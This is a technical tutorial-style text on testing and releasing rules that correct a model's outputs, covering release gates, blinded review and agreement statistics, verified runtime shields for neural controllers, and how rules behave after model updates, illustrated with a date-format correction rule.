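A reviewer can plant faults in the date rule by removing the condition on the sender, changing a limit of 12 to 11, or making the action do nothing. Changing the limit affects only dates that contain the number 12. If the test set has none, the faulty rule will pass, so the set needs at least one such date.

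### Setting limits for release

A release gate turns test results into a decision to release or block. Chen and colleagues divide its decisions into four outcomes.

| | Gate releases | Gate blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Right fix | Correct release | False rejection |
| Wrong fix | False acceptance | Safe non-release |

Blocking every fix can be the right decision. Seven of the study's 73 tasks had no correct fix in the pool.

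A gate that checks only whether a program runs is very weak. In an earlier 33-task study by the same group, a gate that required an error-free run and output of the right type released 80% of wrong fixes. Checking the output against the task's requirements, still on ordinary inputs, cut this to 36%.

People should set a gate's limits before they see the results. Chen and colleagues did this for their methods of choosing test inputs. To pass, a method had to reduce false acceptances by a statistically significant amount, bring them to 10% or less, and raise false rejections by less than 5 percentage points. Two methods failed even though part of their results looked good:

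- GPT-5.6-luna marked the inputs on which it thought the old result no longer applied, and the gate discarded them. False acceptances fell from 41.0% only to 15.7%, because the model had discarded many of the inputs that revealed the change.
- Inputs from another model, qwen3.6, brought false acceptances down to 9.4% on the pool with harder wrong fixes. But false rejections rose from 1.0% to 8.3%.

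The researchers also had each of four models write test inputs for its own fixes. All four then released fewer wrong fixes, but none of the reductions was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

A gate also needs suitable test data. Suppose a developer randomly divides one month's letters in two, builds the date rule on one half and tests it on the other. Both halves come from the same suppliers, use the same templates and went through the same version of the model. The test can catch a rule that works only on the letters used to build it, but passing is weak evidence that the rule will work on letters from new suppliers or from the next month. A sample from a later month that includes suppliers absent from the first month is a harder test.

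### Blinded review

To count harms, someone has to decide which outputs are right, and people may judge a correction more kindly if they know it came from the rule. In Dai and Wang's test of guardrails, for instance, the reviewers could see which runs had guardrails. Blinding reviewers keeps them from knowing which outputs the rule corrected.

Annotators can sometimes recognise a question's intended category even after its label is removed. Ko and colleagues prepared 80 financial questions for five blinded annotators, who had to decide whether each called for a number, a request for information, a clarification or a refusal. Before labelling began, an audit found that all 18 questions meant to lack one input had no background text. This made the group recognisable at a glance, so the researchers rewrote those questions.

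Chen and colleagues used blinded review to check whether their hidden tests demanded more than the tasks required. GPT-5.6-luna had audited the 73 sets of tests and flagged 20 as too demanding. Three people then reviewed 40 sets, including 11 of the flagged ones, without seeing the audit's conclusions. None of them thought any of those 11 was too demanding. This result is reassuring, but the review was not independent, because one reviewer was the paper's first author, who had helped write the tests and knew the results.

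Other models gave different answers on the same 40 sets. Claude Opus 5.5 objected to none, while the larger GPT-5.6-sol objected to 13, including 7 of the original 11. A reviewer who uses a language model in place of people should therefore compare its judgements with people's on a sample first.

High agreement between reviewers can also mislead. Chen and colleagues' three reviewers agreed on 37, 38 and 39 of the 40 sets, depending on the pair, which averages 95%. But they made only 4 objections in 120 judgements, and people who object that rarely will agree on about 93.6% of cases by chance. Fleiss' kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the reviewers achieved:

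κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.950 − 0.936) / (1 − 0.936) ≈ 0.22.

Such a low value doesn't prove that the reviewers were careless. With so few objections, one more or one fewer would change it considerably.

To measure reviewers' errors, an auditor can mix in cases with known answers. If reviewers miss a share m of all harms and raise no false alarms, the harm rate they observe is (1 − m) times the true rate, so the auditor should divide the upper bound on the harm rate by 1 − m. With a miss rate of 20%, a bound of 1% becomes 1.25%. Reviewers who wrongly call 1% of good corrections harmful will report about three harms in 299 firings even if the rule is perfect, so a perfect rule would usually fail a test that allows no harms.

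For the date rule, readers should write down the delivery date without seeing the model's date or the rule's. Even then, a reader who sees 03/04/2026 under an American address may assume the month comes first, the same assumption built into the rule. Blinding can't remove an error that the reader and the rule share, so readers also need other evidence, such as the purchase order or an answer from the supplier.

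### A release decision for the date rule

Suppose the reviewers reject the first version of the date rule because its harm per firing could be as high as 27%. They look up the 24 letters in the original sample whose dates it made wrong:

- 11 spelled out the month.
- 8 had a day above 12.
- 3 had ambiguous dates that the model had read correctly.
- 2 came from the American office of a German company, which writes the day first.

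The developer uses these findings to write version 2. The model also returns the text from which it took each date, and the new rule rereads this text with the month first if all these conditions hold:

- The letter has an American address.
- The text consists of two different numbers, each at most 12, followed by a year.
- The model read the first number as the day.
- No earlier letter from the supplier has a date whose first number is above 12.
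- The letter is not a fax.

The fourth condition protects suppliers who have shown that they write the day first, for example by writing a date such as 25/03/2026. The fifth was added because the rule fired only six times on faxes, which was too few to judge it.

On the original sample, version 2 causes no harms and makes 78 repairs, if all six firings on faxes were repairs. This result can't justify release, because the developer chose the conditions by looking at the harms in that sample. The reviewers therefore set limits for a test on new data. Version 2 must pass replay and all the chosen inputs, repair at least 80% of the outputs on which it fires, and have a 95% upper confidence bound on harms per firing below 3%. With 400 firings, the exact binomial bound allows at most six harms.

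The following month, the rule runs in the background and its results go only to the reviewers. It fires about 2,100 times on 50,000 dates. To keep the checked firings independent, the reviewers pick 400 suppliers at random and check one firing from each. This sample gives a small supplier as much weight as a large one, so they also check ten firings from each of the ten largest suppliers and find no harms.

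Two readers determine each date from the letter and the purchase order without seeing either output, and a third reader settles disagreements. These are the results for the 400 suppliers.

| Outcome | Firings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | 370 | 92.5% |
| Harm | 4 | 1.0% |
| Wrong before and after | 26 | 6.5% |

The upper bound on harm per firing is 2.3% if the readers missed no errors. The reviewers had also mixed in 50 letters whose suppliers had confirmed that the day came first, and the readers got 49 right. This puts the upper bound on the readers' miss rate at 9.1%, which raises the bound on harm to 2.5%. Both bounds hold together with at least 90% confidence. Version 2 also passes replay and the tests on chosen inputs, so it meets every limit.

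All four harms involved new suppliers with no earlier letters on file. Excluding new suppliers would eliminate the harms seen in the test, but this change would create a version 3 that needs a fresh test, because the reviewers used the test data to choose it. They release version 2 as tested and save the idea for later.

They also keep a record that would let someone else check or reverse the decision. Omran and colleagues' system, for example, stores who approved a rule, when, and for which cases, and it backs up all the rules before each change. A switch disables a rule without deleting its history, and the agent's original output stays available beside the corrected one.

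| Entry | What the record contains |
|---|---|
| Rule | The full text of version 2, including how it recognises an American address |
| Data | The original corrections, the 2,000 dates used to narrow the trigger, and the new firings used only for testing |
| Model | The exact version and settings of the model that reads the dates |
| Tests | The replayed cases, the chosen inputs, the limits, and all counts and bounds |
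| People | The readers, the person who approved the release, and the date |
| Withdrawal | The events that switch the rule off |

The reviewers agree on three events that switch the rule off. If the vendor changes the model, the rule stays off until someone has repeated the tests. The rule is also switched off if a monthly check of 100 random firings finds seven or more harms. If the true harm rate is 2.5%, this will happen by chance in about 1% of months. If the rate has risen to 10%, a single check has about an 88% chance of detecting the problem.

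The third event is a change in the policy or convention behind the rule. Kim and colleagues describe a British advertising rule that used to prohibit gambling advertisements that appealed more to children than to adults. Since 2022, it has prohibited any that appeal strongly to children, whatever their appeal to adults, unless the advertiser has taken steps to limit the appeal to children. A program that still applied the old rule would approve a casino advertisement with a cartoon mascot, which the new rule prohibits. For the date rule, the equivalent would be an American supplier's notice that its letters will put the day first from next month.

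## When the rule depends on a learned model

A correction rule can behave differently even if nobody edits it, because it may depend on a model that someone else trains and replaces. The rule may imitate a model, learn from a model's labels, call a model in its trigger, or use a language model to carry out its action. It also depends on the base model, since a correction is useful only while that model still makes the errors it corrects.

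### Programs that imitate a neural network

Sometimes the target is a neural network. A developer may want a short program that behaves like the network, because a verifier can prove properties of the short program. The developer has to feed the network inputs and record its outputs to learn what it does.

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, did this with networks that control physical systems. One network keeps a pendulum upright by reading its angle η and angular velocity ω and choosing a control action. The synthesis program looks for two numbers, θ₁ and θ₂, for which

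action = θ₁η + θ₂ω

comes close to the network's choice. It simulates each candidate, penalises the squared difference between the two actions at every step, and adds a large penalty if the pendulum enters an unsafe state. For one version of the task, it settled on −12.05 and −5.87.

A formula this simple makes a proof possible. A solver looks for a function E of the pendulum's state with three properties:

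- E is above zero in every unsafe state.
- E is at or below zero in every starting state.
- E never rises from one step to the next while the program is in control.

E therefore starts at or below zero and stays there, so the pendulum never reaches an unsafe state, however long the program runs.

This proof doesn't apply to the network, which may choose a different action from the program in some states. When Zhu and colleagues limited the angle to 23°, the network alone became unsafe in 60 of 1,000 simulated runs. They therefore use the program as a shield. At each step, the shield predicts the state the network's action would produce. If E would be at or below zero, the network acts. Otherwise the program acts, which is safe because the program never raises E. With the shield, none of the 1,000 runs became unsafe, and the program intervened only 65 times in 5 million steps.

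The network stays in control most of the time because it performs better. The next table gives the average number of steps each system took to reach a steady state.

| System | Unsafe runs, network alone | Interventions in 1,000 runs | Steps, network with shield | Steps, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 60 of 1,000 | 65 | 44 | 59 |
| Self-driving car | 61 of 1,000 | 236 | 146 | 514 |
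| Oscillator | 371 of 1,000 | 93,703 | 694 | 1,135 |

For the oscillator, 74% of the shield's interventions prevented an unsafe decision, and the other roughly 24,000 were unnecessary. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the large penalty for unsafe states, which made the program behave less like the network. Imitation and safety can conflict because a program that perfectly copied an unsafe network would make the same unsafe decisions.

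The guarantee also depends on the equations that predict the next state. When the researchers added 0.3 kg to the pendulum, they had to synthesise a new shield. That took 581 seconds, while training one of the networks in this experiment took at least 1,500 seconds.

### A verified program in an unverified combination

*Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a faster alternative called Aegis. Its program is also a simple formula. Shi and colleagues warn that imitating an unsafe network can pass on its unsafe behaviour, so Aegis adjusts the formula using the task's reward for safe behaviour. A verifier then checks that the program keeps the system safe from every starting state, assuming a linear approximation of the system's physics.

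The trigger is much simpler than the one in the 2019 work. If c is the network's command and K is the program's, Aegis delivers

K if |c − K| > λ, and c otherwise.

An optimiser sets the threshold λ by searching in simulation for a value that prevents violations with few unnecessary interventions. For one pendulum, it set λ to about 0.22.

The proof covers a system that the program controls at every step. In practice, the network controls most steps, and its commands can differ from the program's by up to λ. The proof doesn't rule out a series of such commands that leads to an unsafe state. Evidence that the network and program are safe together comes from simulation. Across eight systems, the networks alone violated their safety limits in 7.9% of runs on average, and Aegis reduced this to zero in 1,000 runs per system. For a single system, zero violations in 1,000 independent runs gives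 a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.3% on the probability of a violation per run.

The threshold λ matters as much as the verified program. When Shi and colleagues replaced it with random values, 11.7% of runs violated the limits, more than with no shield. Switching between two controllers can therefore be less safe than using either one alone. A reviewer who sees the word "verified" should ask whether the proof covers only the program or the whole system that will run.

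Aegis needed fewer interventions than the 2019 method, averaging 313 per 1,000 runs instead of 473. However, systems took 23.6 steps to settle with Aegis, compared with 13.3 for the networks alone and 25.1 for the programs alone. Adding the shield therefore removed most of the networks' advantage in settling time.

### Approximate equivalence

A developer might try to avoid the problem by showing that the program and the network always agree. This is impossible in general because no algorithm can decide whether two arbitrary programs give the same result on every input. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, use a weaker definition. A program f is approximately equivalent to a target f* if

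P(f(x) ≠ f*(x)) ≤ ε,

where x is a random input from the population on which the program will run. The developer can't calculate this probability exactly, so they compare the two on a random sample.

A program can pass this comparison and still disagree with the target on rare inputs. Suppose a company replaces a large date-reading model with a short program, and the two disagree on one date in 1,000. The program has a 37% chance of matching the model on every date in a sample of 1,000. If the company processes 50,000 dates a month, the program would give a different answer about 50 times a month. For a program fixed in advance, the company needs 2,995 matches in a row to be 95% confident that the rate of disagreement is at most 0.1%. This is practical when the target is a model, since each label takes only some computing time.

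If the developer picks the program because it matches the sample, the calculation must allow for that choice. SynGuar's bound does so by counting the candidate rules. Chan and Cotterell instead use the probability p(f) that a language model gives to the program before anyone draws the sample. With confidence 1 − δ, every program that matches the target on all N inputs has

rate of disagreement ≤ (ln(1/p(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / N.

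For a program with probability 10⁻²⁰, a sample of 10,000 and 95% confidence, the limit is (46.1 + 3.0) / 10,000, or about 0.5%.

Their method requests labels for only the informative inputs in the sample, rather than all N, and stops when one group of programs that agree on the whole sample holds more than half of the remaining probability. However, it returns the wrong group if that group started with more probability than the right one and fits every answer so far. Chan and Cotterell found that the language model's poorly calibrated probabilities limited accuracy. If the target is a model, checking all N inputs is practical, so a developer can remove the risk of returning the wrong group by comparing the final program with the target on every input.

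The sample of states used to compare controllers can be misleading. Zhu and colleagues compared the program and the network in states that the program reached in simulation, but the network may reach other states when it is in control.

### Labels that come from a model

Agreement with a model is weak evidence of correctness if the model is often wrong. Suppose the labelling model is wrong on a share q of inputs, and the rule's results differ from the model's labels on a share ε. The true error rate of the results then lies between |q − ε| and q + ε. If q is 5% and ε is 1%, testing against the model's labels gives an error rate of 1%, but the true rate is between 4% and 6%.

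The damage is greatest when the model's mistakes follow a pattern, because a synthesis program can learn the pattern. For example, a labelling model might always read dates with slashes month first. It would label a German supplier's 03/04/2026 as 4 March, although the supplier meant 3 April. A rule that swaps day and month in every date with slashes fits these labels. If the same model labels the held-out outputs, it also marks the rule's harms as repairs, and collecting more of its labels makes the wrong result look more certain.

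To check for blind spots that the labelling model shares with the base model, people should label a random sample of outputs without seeing the model's answers. The sample must include outputs that the rule left alone, because those will contain the errors that it should have corrected but missed. Using a second model instead of people is a weaker check, since it may have the same blind spots.

### Triggers that contain a model

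A trigger often tests something that ordinary code can't detect, such as whether a scanned address is American or whether someone in a photo is holding a bat. A developer can use a neural network for the test, but the network's mistakes then affect which rule the synthesis program chooses.

*Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Barnaby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who wants to crop out each person holding a baseball bat. The user marks three people in a photo. An object-detection network misses the middle person's bat, so the correct program returns only two people. Since this contradicts the user's example, the synthesizer discards the correct program.

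The same thing can happen with the date rule. Suppose the network fails to recognise one of the three corrected letters as American. "Swap for American senders" then leaves that date unchanged and no longer fits the corrections. "Swap always" still fits all three because it doesn't use the network, so a single wrong prediction leaves the more harmful rule in place of the safer one.

SmartLabel, a tool by Barnaby and colleagues, keeps programs that could be right if the network has made a mistake. It uses conformal prediction, which replaces the network's single answer with a set of plausible answers. The method uses labelled data to make the sets large enough to contain the right answer with a chosen probability.

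In one example, a user wants to count the handwritten amounts above 5 in a ledger. The amounts are 3, a digit that could be 0 or 8, a digit that could be 6 or 9, and 7. The user says the answer is 2. If the network reads the second amount as 8, the correct program returns 3, and an ordinary synthesis tool would discard it. SmartLabel instead calculates every result each program could give and keeps the program if 2 is among them.

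| Program | Possible results | After the user says the second digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Count digits above 5 | 2 or 3 | 2 |
| Count digits that are 7 or 8 | 1 or 2 | 1 (eliminated) |
| Count digits below 4 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Count digits from 3 to 7 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |

Allowing for the network's mistakes creates more ambiguity, since all four programs survive at first. SmartLabel resolves this by asking the user what the program should return for a new input or what a particular image shows. Like Socrates, it prioritizes questions that would eliminate many programs whatever the answer. After each answer, it recalculates the possible results using everything the user has said, a procedure that Barnaby and colleagues call constrained conformal evaluation. It stops when no further question could distinguish the remaining programs.

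SmartLabel found the intended program for 98% of 112 tasks in image editing, arithmetic with handwritten digits and image search, using an average of 4.9 rounds of questions. Earlier methods that relied on the network's single answer found it for at most 65% of the tasks.

This result assumes that the user answers correctly and that new inputs resemble those used to set the size of the prediction sets. It also requires every set to contain the correct answer. If each of ten sets does so with 95% probability, independently of the others, all ten do so only about 60% of the time.

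Finding the intended program doesn't correct the network either. The photo-cropping program can be exactly what the user wanted and still leave out the person in the middle, because the detector misses the bat. A reviewer therefore has to test the trigger's network separately, on data with the same proportions as real data. Suppose 3,000 of a company's 50,000 monthly letters are American. The network recognises 95% of these and mislabels 2% of the others as American. The rule then fires on 2,850 American letters and 940 others, so about a quarter of the letters it fires on are the wrong ones, even though the network makes few mistakes overall.

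Prediction sets can also help after release. If the set for a sender contains both "American" and "not American", the rule can send the letter to a person for review instead of choosing. The developer should also record the network's answer each time the rule fires. Otherwise, nobody can tell later whether a harm came from the rule's logic or from a misread address.

### Corrections that a language model carries out

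Some rules contain only a written instruction, such as "American suppliers write the month first, so check the date again", which a language model reads before producing a new output. If results improve, the cause may be the information in the instruction, the second attempt, or a prompt that made the model more careful.

Extra attempts alone can produce a large improvement. A model that solves a task 10% of the time has a 34% chance of solving it at least once in four independent attempts. A fair comparison therefore gives every method the same number of attempts.

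İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content*, also used placebos to separate the content of a correction from its form. The study tested very small code-writing models (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters), with comparisons and decision rules fixed in advance. On 40 tasks that earlier attempts had not solved, the models received information about error patterns in failed programs. In the placebo condition, they received a prompt with the same structure but without the task-relevant information. Every condition allowed four attempts, and a task counted as solved if any attempt passed the public tests.

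The models solved 10 tasks with the real information and 12 with the placebo. A second experiment put the information into an adapter, a small set of trained weights added to a model whose original weights stay unchanged. Models solved 8 tasks with this adapter, 8 with no adapter, and 10 with a placebo adapter trained on errors matched to the wrong tasks.

İşcan would credit the error information only if a method beat both the unassisted model and the placebo. Neither method did, but this doesn't prove the information was useless. If we treat the two counts in the first experiment as independent, a rough 95% interval for the effect of the real information runs from 25 percentage points worse to 15 points better. The study didn't test whether the methods were equivalent, and it used only public tests, which a wrong program can pass. Larger models may make better use of the same information.

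Placebo controls are useful even where the result may not apply. Dai and Wang's test compared agents with guardrails to agents without any, so it can't separate the effect of the rules' content from the effect of a longer, more cautious prompt. A placebo could have contained the same number of guardrails in the same format, written for unrelated tasks. For the date instruction, a reviewer could use "Check the date again carefully" as one control and an instruction about a different error as another. If these controls produce as many repairs as the original instruction and no more harms, the sentence about American suppliers adds no measurable benefit.

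### Instructions learned from an agent's own runs

Some agents write such instructions themselves by summarising what went wrong in earlier tasks and storing the summary. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) examines how a mistake in a stored rule can persist after the rule is deleted. When the agent follows the bad rule, its actions go into the record of that run. A language model that draws lessons from the record can then infer the same rule again.

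Suppose an agent has stored the rule "always swap the day and month", and nobody complains about the dates it ruins. The records then contain many swapped dates in runs marked successful. Deleting the rule leaves these records in place, so the rule may reappear in the next summary.

Wang and colleagues compared agents that stored only records of past runs with agents that also stored rules drawn from those records. They tested three language models on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. In seven of the nine combinations of model and task type, the agents that also stored rules did worse on held-out tasks. With Llama-4-Scout on the science tasks, success fell from 20.0% to 7.2%. This is consistent with bad rules leading to more bad rules, but the rules may instead have displaced more useful records, because an agent could retrieve only a limited amount of material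 for each task.

Their alternative keeps the records but writes new guidance for each task and deletes it afterwards. One of its four modes examines failed runs, comparing them with a successful run when one is available, and writes advice on what to avoid. The method had the highest success rate in seven of the nine combinations. But it also learned which mode to use, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of deleting the guidance or of the advice on avoiding failures.

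Temporary guidance is harder to audit because no fixed rule exists to approve before release. Developers who store rules can reduce the risk by recording which rules were active in each run. When they withdraw a rule, they can exclude the affected runs from the material used to write new rules.

### Updates to the base model

The date rule shows how an improved model can produce worse results. Suppose the vendor releases a version that reads day and month correctly in every American date but otherwise behaves as before. The company keeps the original rule. On the 2,000 held-out dates from the first section, the results change as follows.

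| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the rule | 1,700 | 1,784 |
| Repairs | 84 | 0 |
| Harms | 24 | 108 |
| Right after the rule | 1,760 | 1,676 |

The model's own accuracy rises from 85.0% to 89.2%, but the accuracy of what the company receives falls from 88.0% to 83.8%. The 84 dates the rule used to repair are now right, so the rule's swap makes them wrong.

A partial improvement can make the rule harmful. If the new version corrects a share u of those 84 errors, the rule makes 84(1 − u) repairs and 24 + 84u harms. The two are equal at u = 60/168, or 36%. If an error the rule introduces is three times as serious as one it repairs, the rule stops being worthwhile when the new version corrects 3.6% of the 84 errors.

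Monitoring the firing rate won't reveal this change. The trigger tests only the sender, so the rule still fires on 120 of the 2,000 dates. Version 2 from the previous section behaves differently because it also checks that the model read the first number as the day. If the new model reads every date correctly, version 2 stops firing on the 370 sampled dates it used to repair. It still fires on the 4 it harmed, where suppliers had put the day first. The number of harms stays the same, but the share of firings that do harm rises from 1% to 100%. Monthly firings would fall from about 2,100 to about 20. Anyone monitoring them would notice the drop, but there would be too few for the monthly check of 100.

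Wang and colleagues found evidence that corrective rules can help one model and hurt another. Their comparison included ExpeL, which extracts general rules from an agent's experience, and ReAct, which works without them. The table shows success rates on held-out tasks.

| Model | Household tasks, ReAct | Household tasks, ExpeL | Shopping, ReAct | Shopping, ExpeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | 29.3% | 7.2% | 33.3% | 38.0% |
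| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 70.4% | 88.0% | 36.0% | 47.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 72.7% | 96.7% | 43.3% | 38.6% |

On household tasks, ExpeL produced a large gain with Qwen but cut the agent's successes by three quarters with Llama. A gain measured on one model is therefore weak evidence about another. The experiment doesn't measure how often a fixed rule becomes harmful after a model update, because Qwen and Llama are different models rather than successive versions of one, and each agent built up its own rules.

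Some guarantees still hold after the network is updated. The safety proof for Zhu and colleagues' shield covers any action the network proposes, so it also applies to a new network in the same environment, although the new network may trigger many more interventions. Aegis needs new simulations after an update because its threshold was optimised for the old network's commands.

### What to retest

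Replay can mislead after a model update because an archive usually stores each input with the old model's output. A rule can pass every test on those stored pairs and still damage the new model's outputs. The developer has to run the new model on the stored inputs first, then count repairs and harms with the rule on and off.

The inputs of the 84 repaired dates can provide an early warning because their right answers are already known. The developer runs the current base model on them without the rule. If it reads more than 30 correctly, it has passed the 36% break-even point. The developer should also rerun the old version while it is still available, since a model's answers can vary between runs and the old version may now get some right too. If the model is hosted and the vendor can change it without notice, the developer can repeat the test every day. The test can detect that the rule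 has become unnecessary, but not new kinds of error elsewhere.

An update to any of the other models calls for different tests.

| What changed | What to repeat | What can stay valid |
|---|---|---|
| The base model | Counts of repairs and harms on its new outputs, and the choice of any threshold | Proofs that cover every possible output |
| The model that the rule imitates or that supplies labels | Comparisons with the new model, and human checks of a sample of its labels | Tests against labels from people |
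| The model in the trigger | Its error rates, the size of its prediction sets, and counts of what the trigger matches | Tests of the action alone |
| The language model that carries out the correction | Counts of repairs and harms, including the placebo comparison | Guarantees from a program that checks every result |
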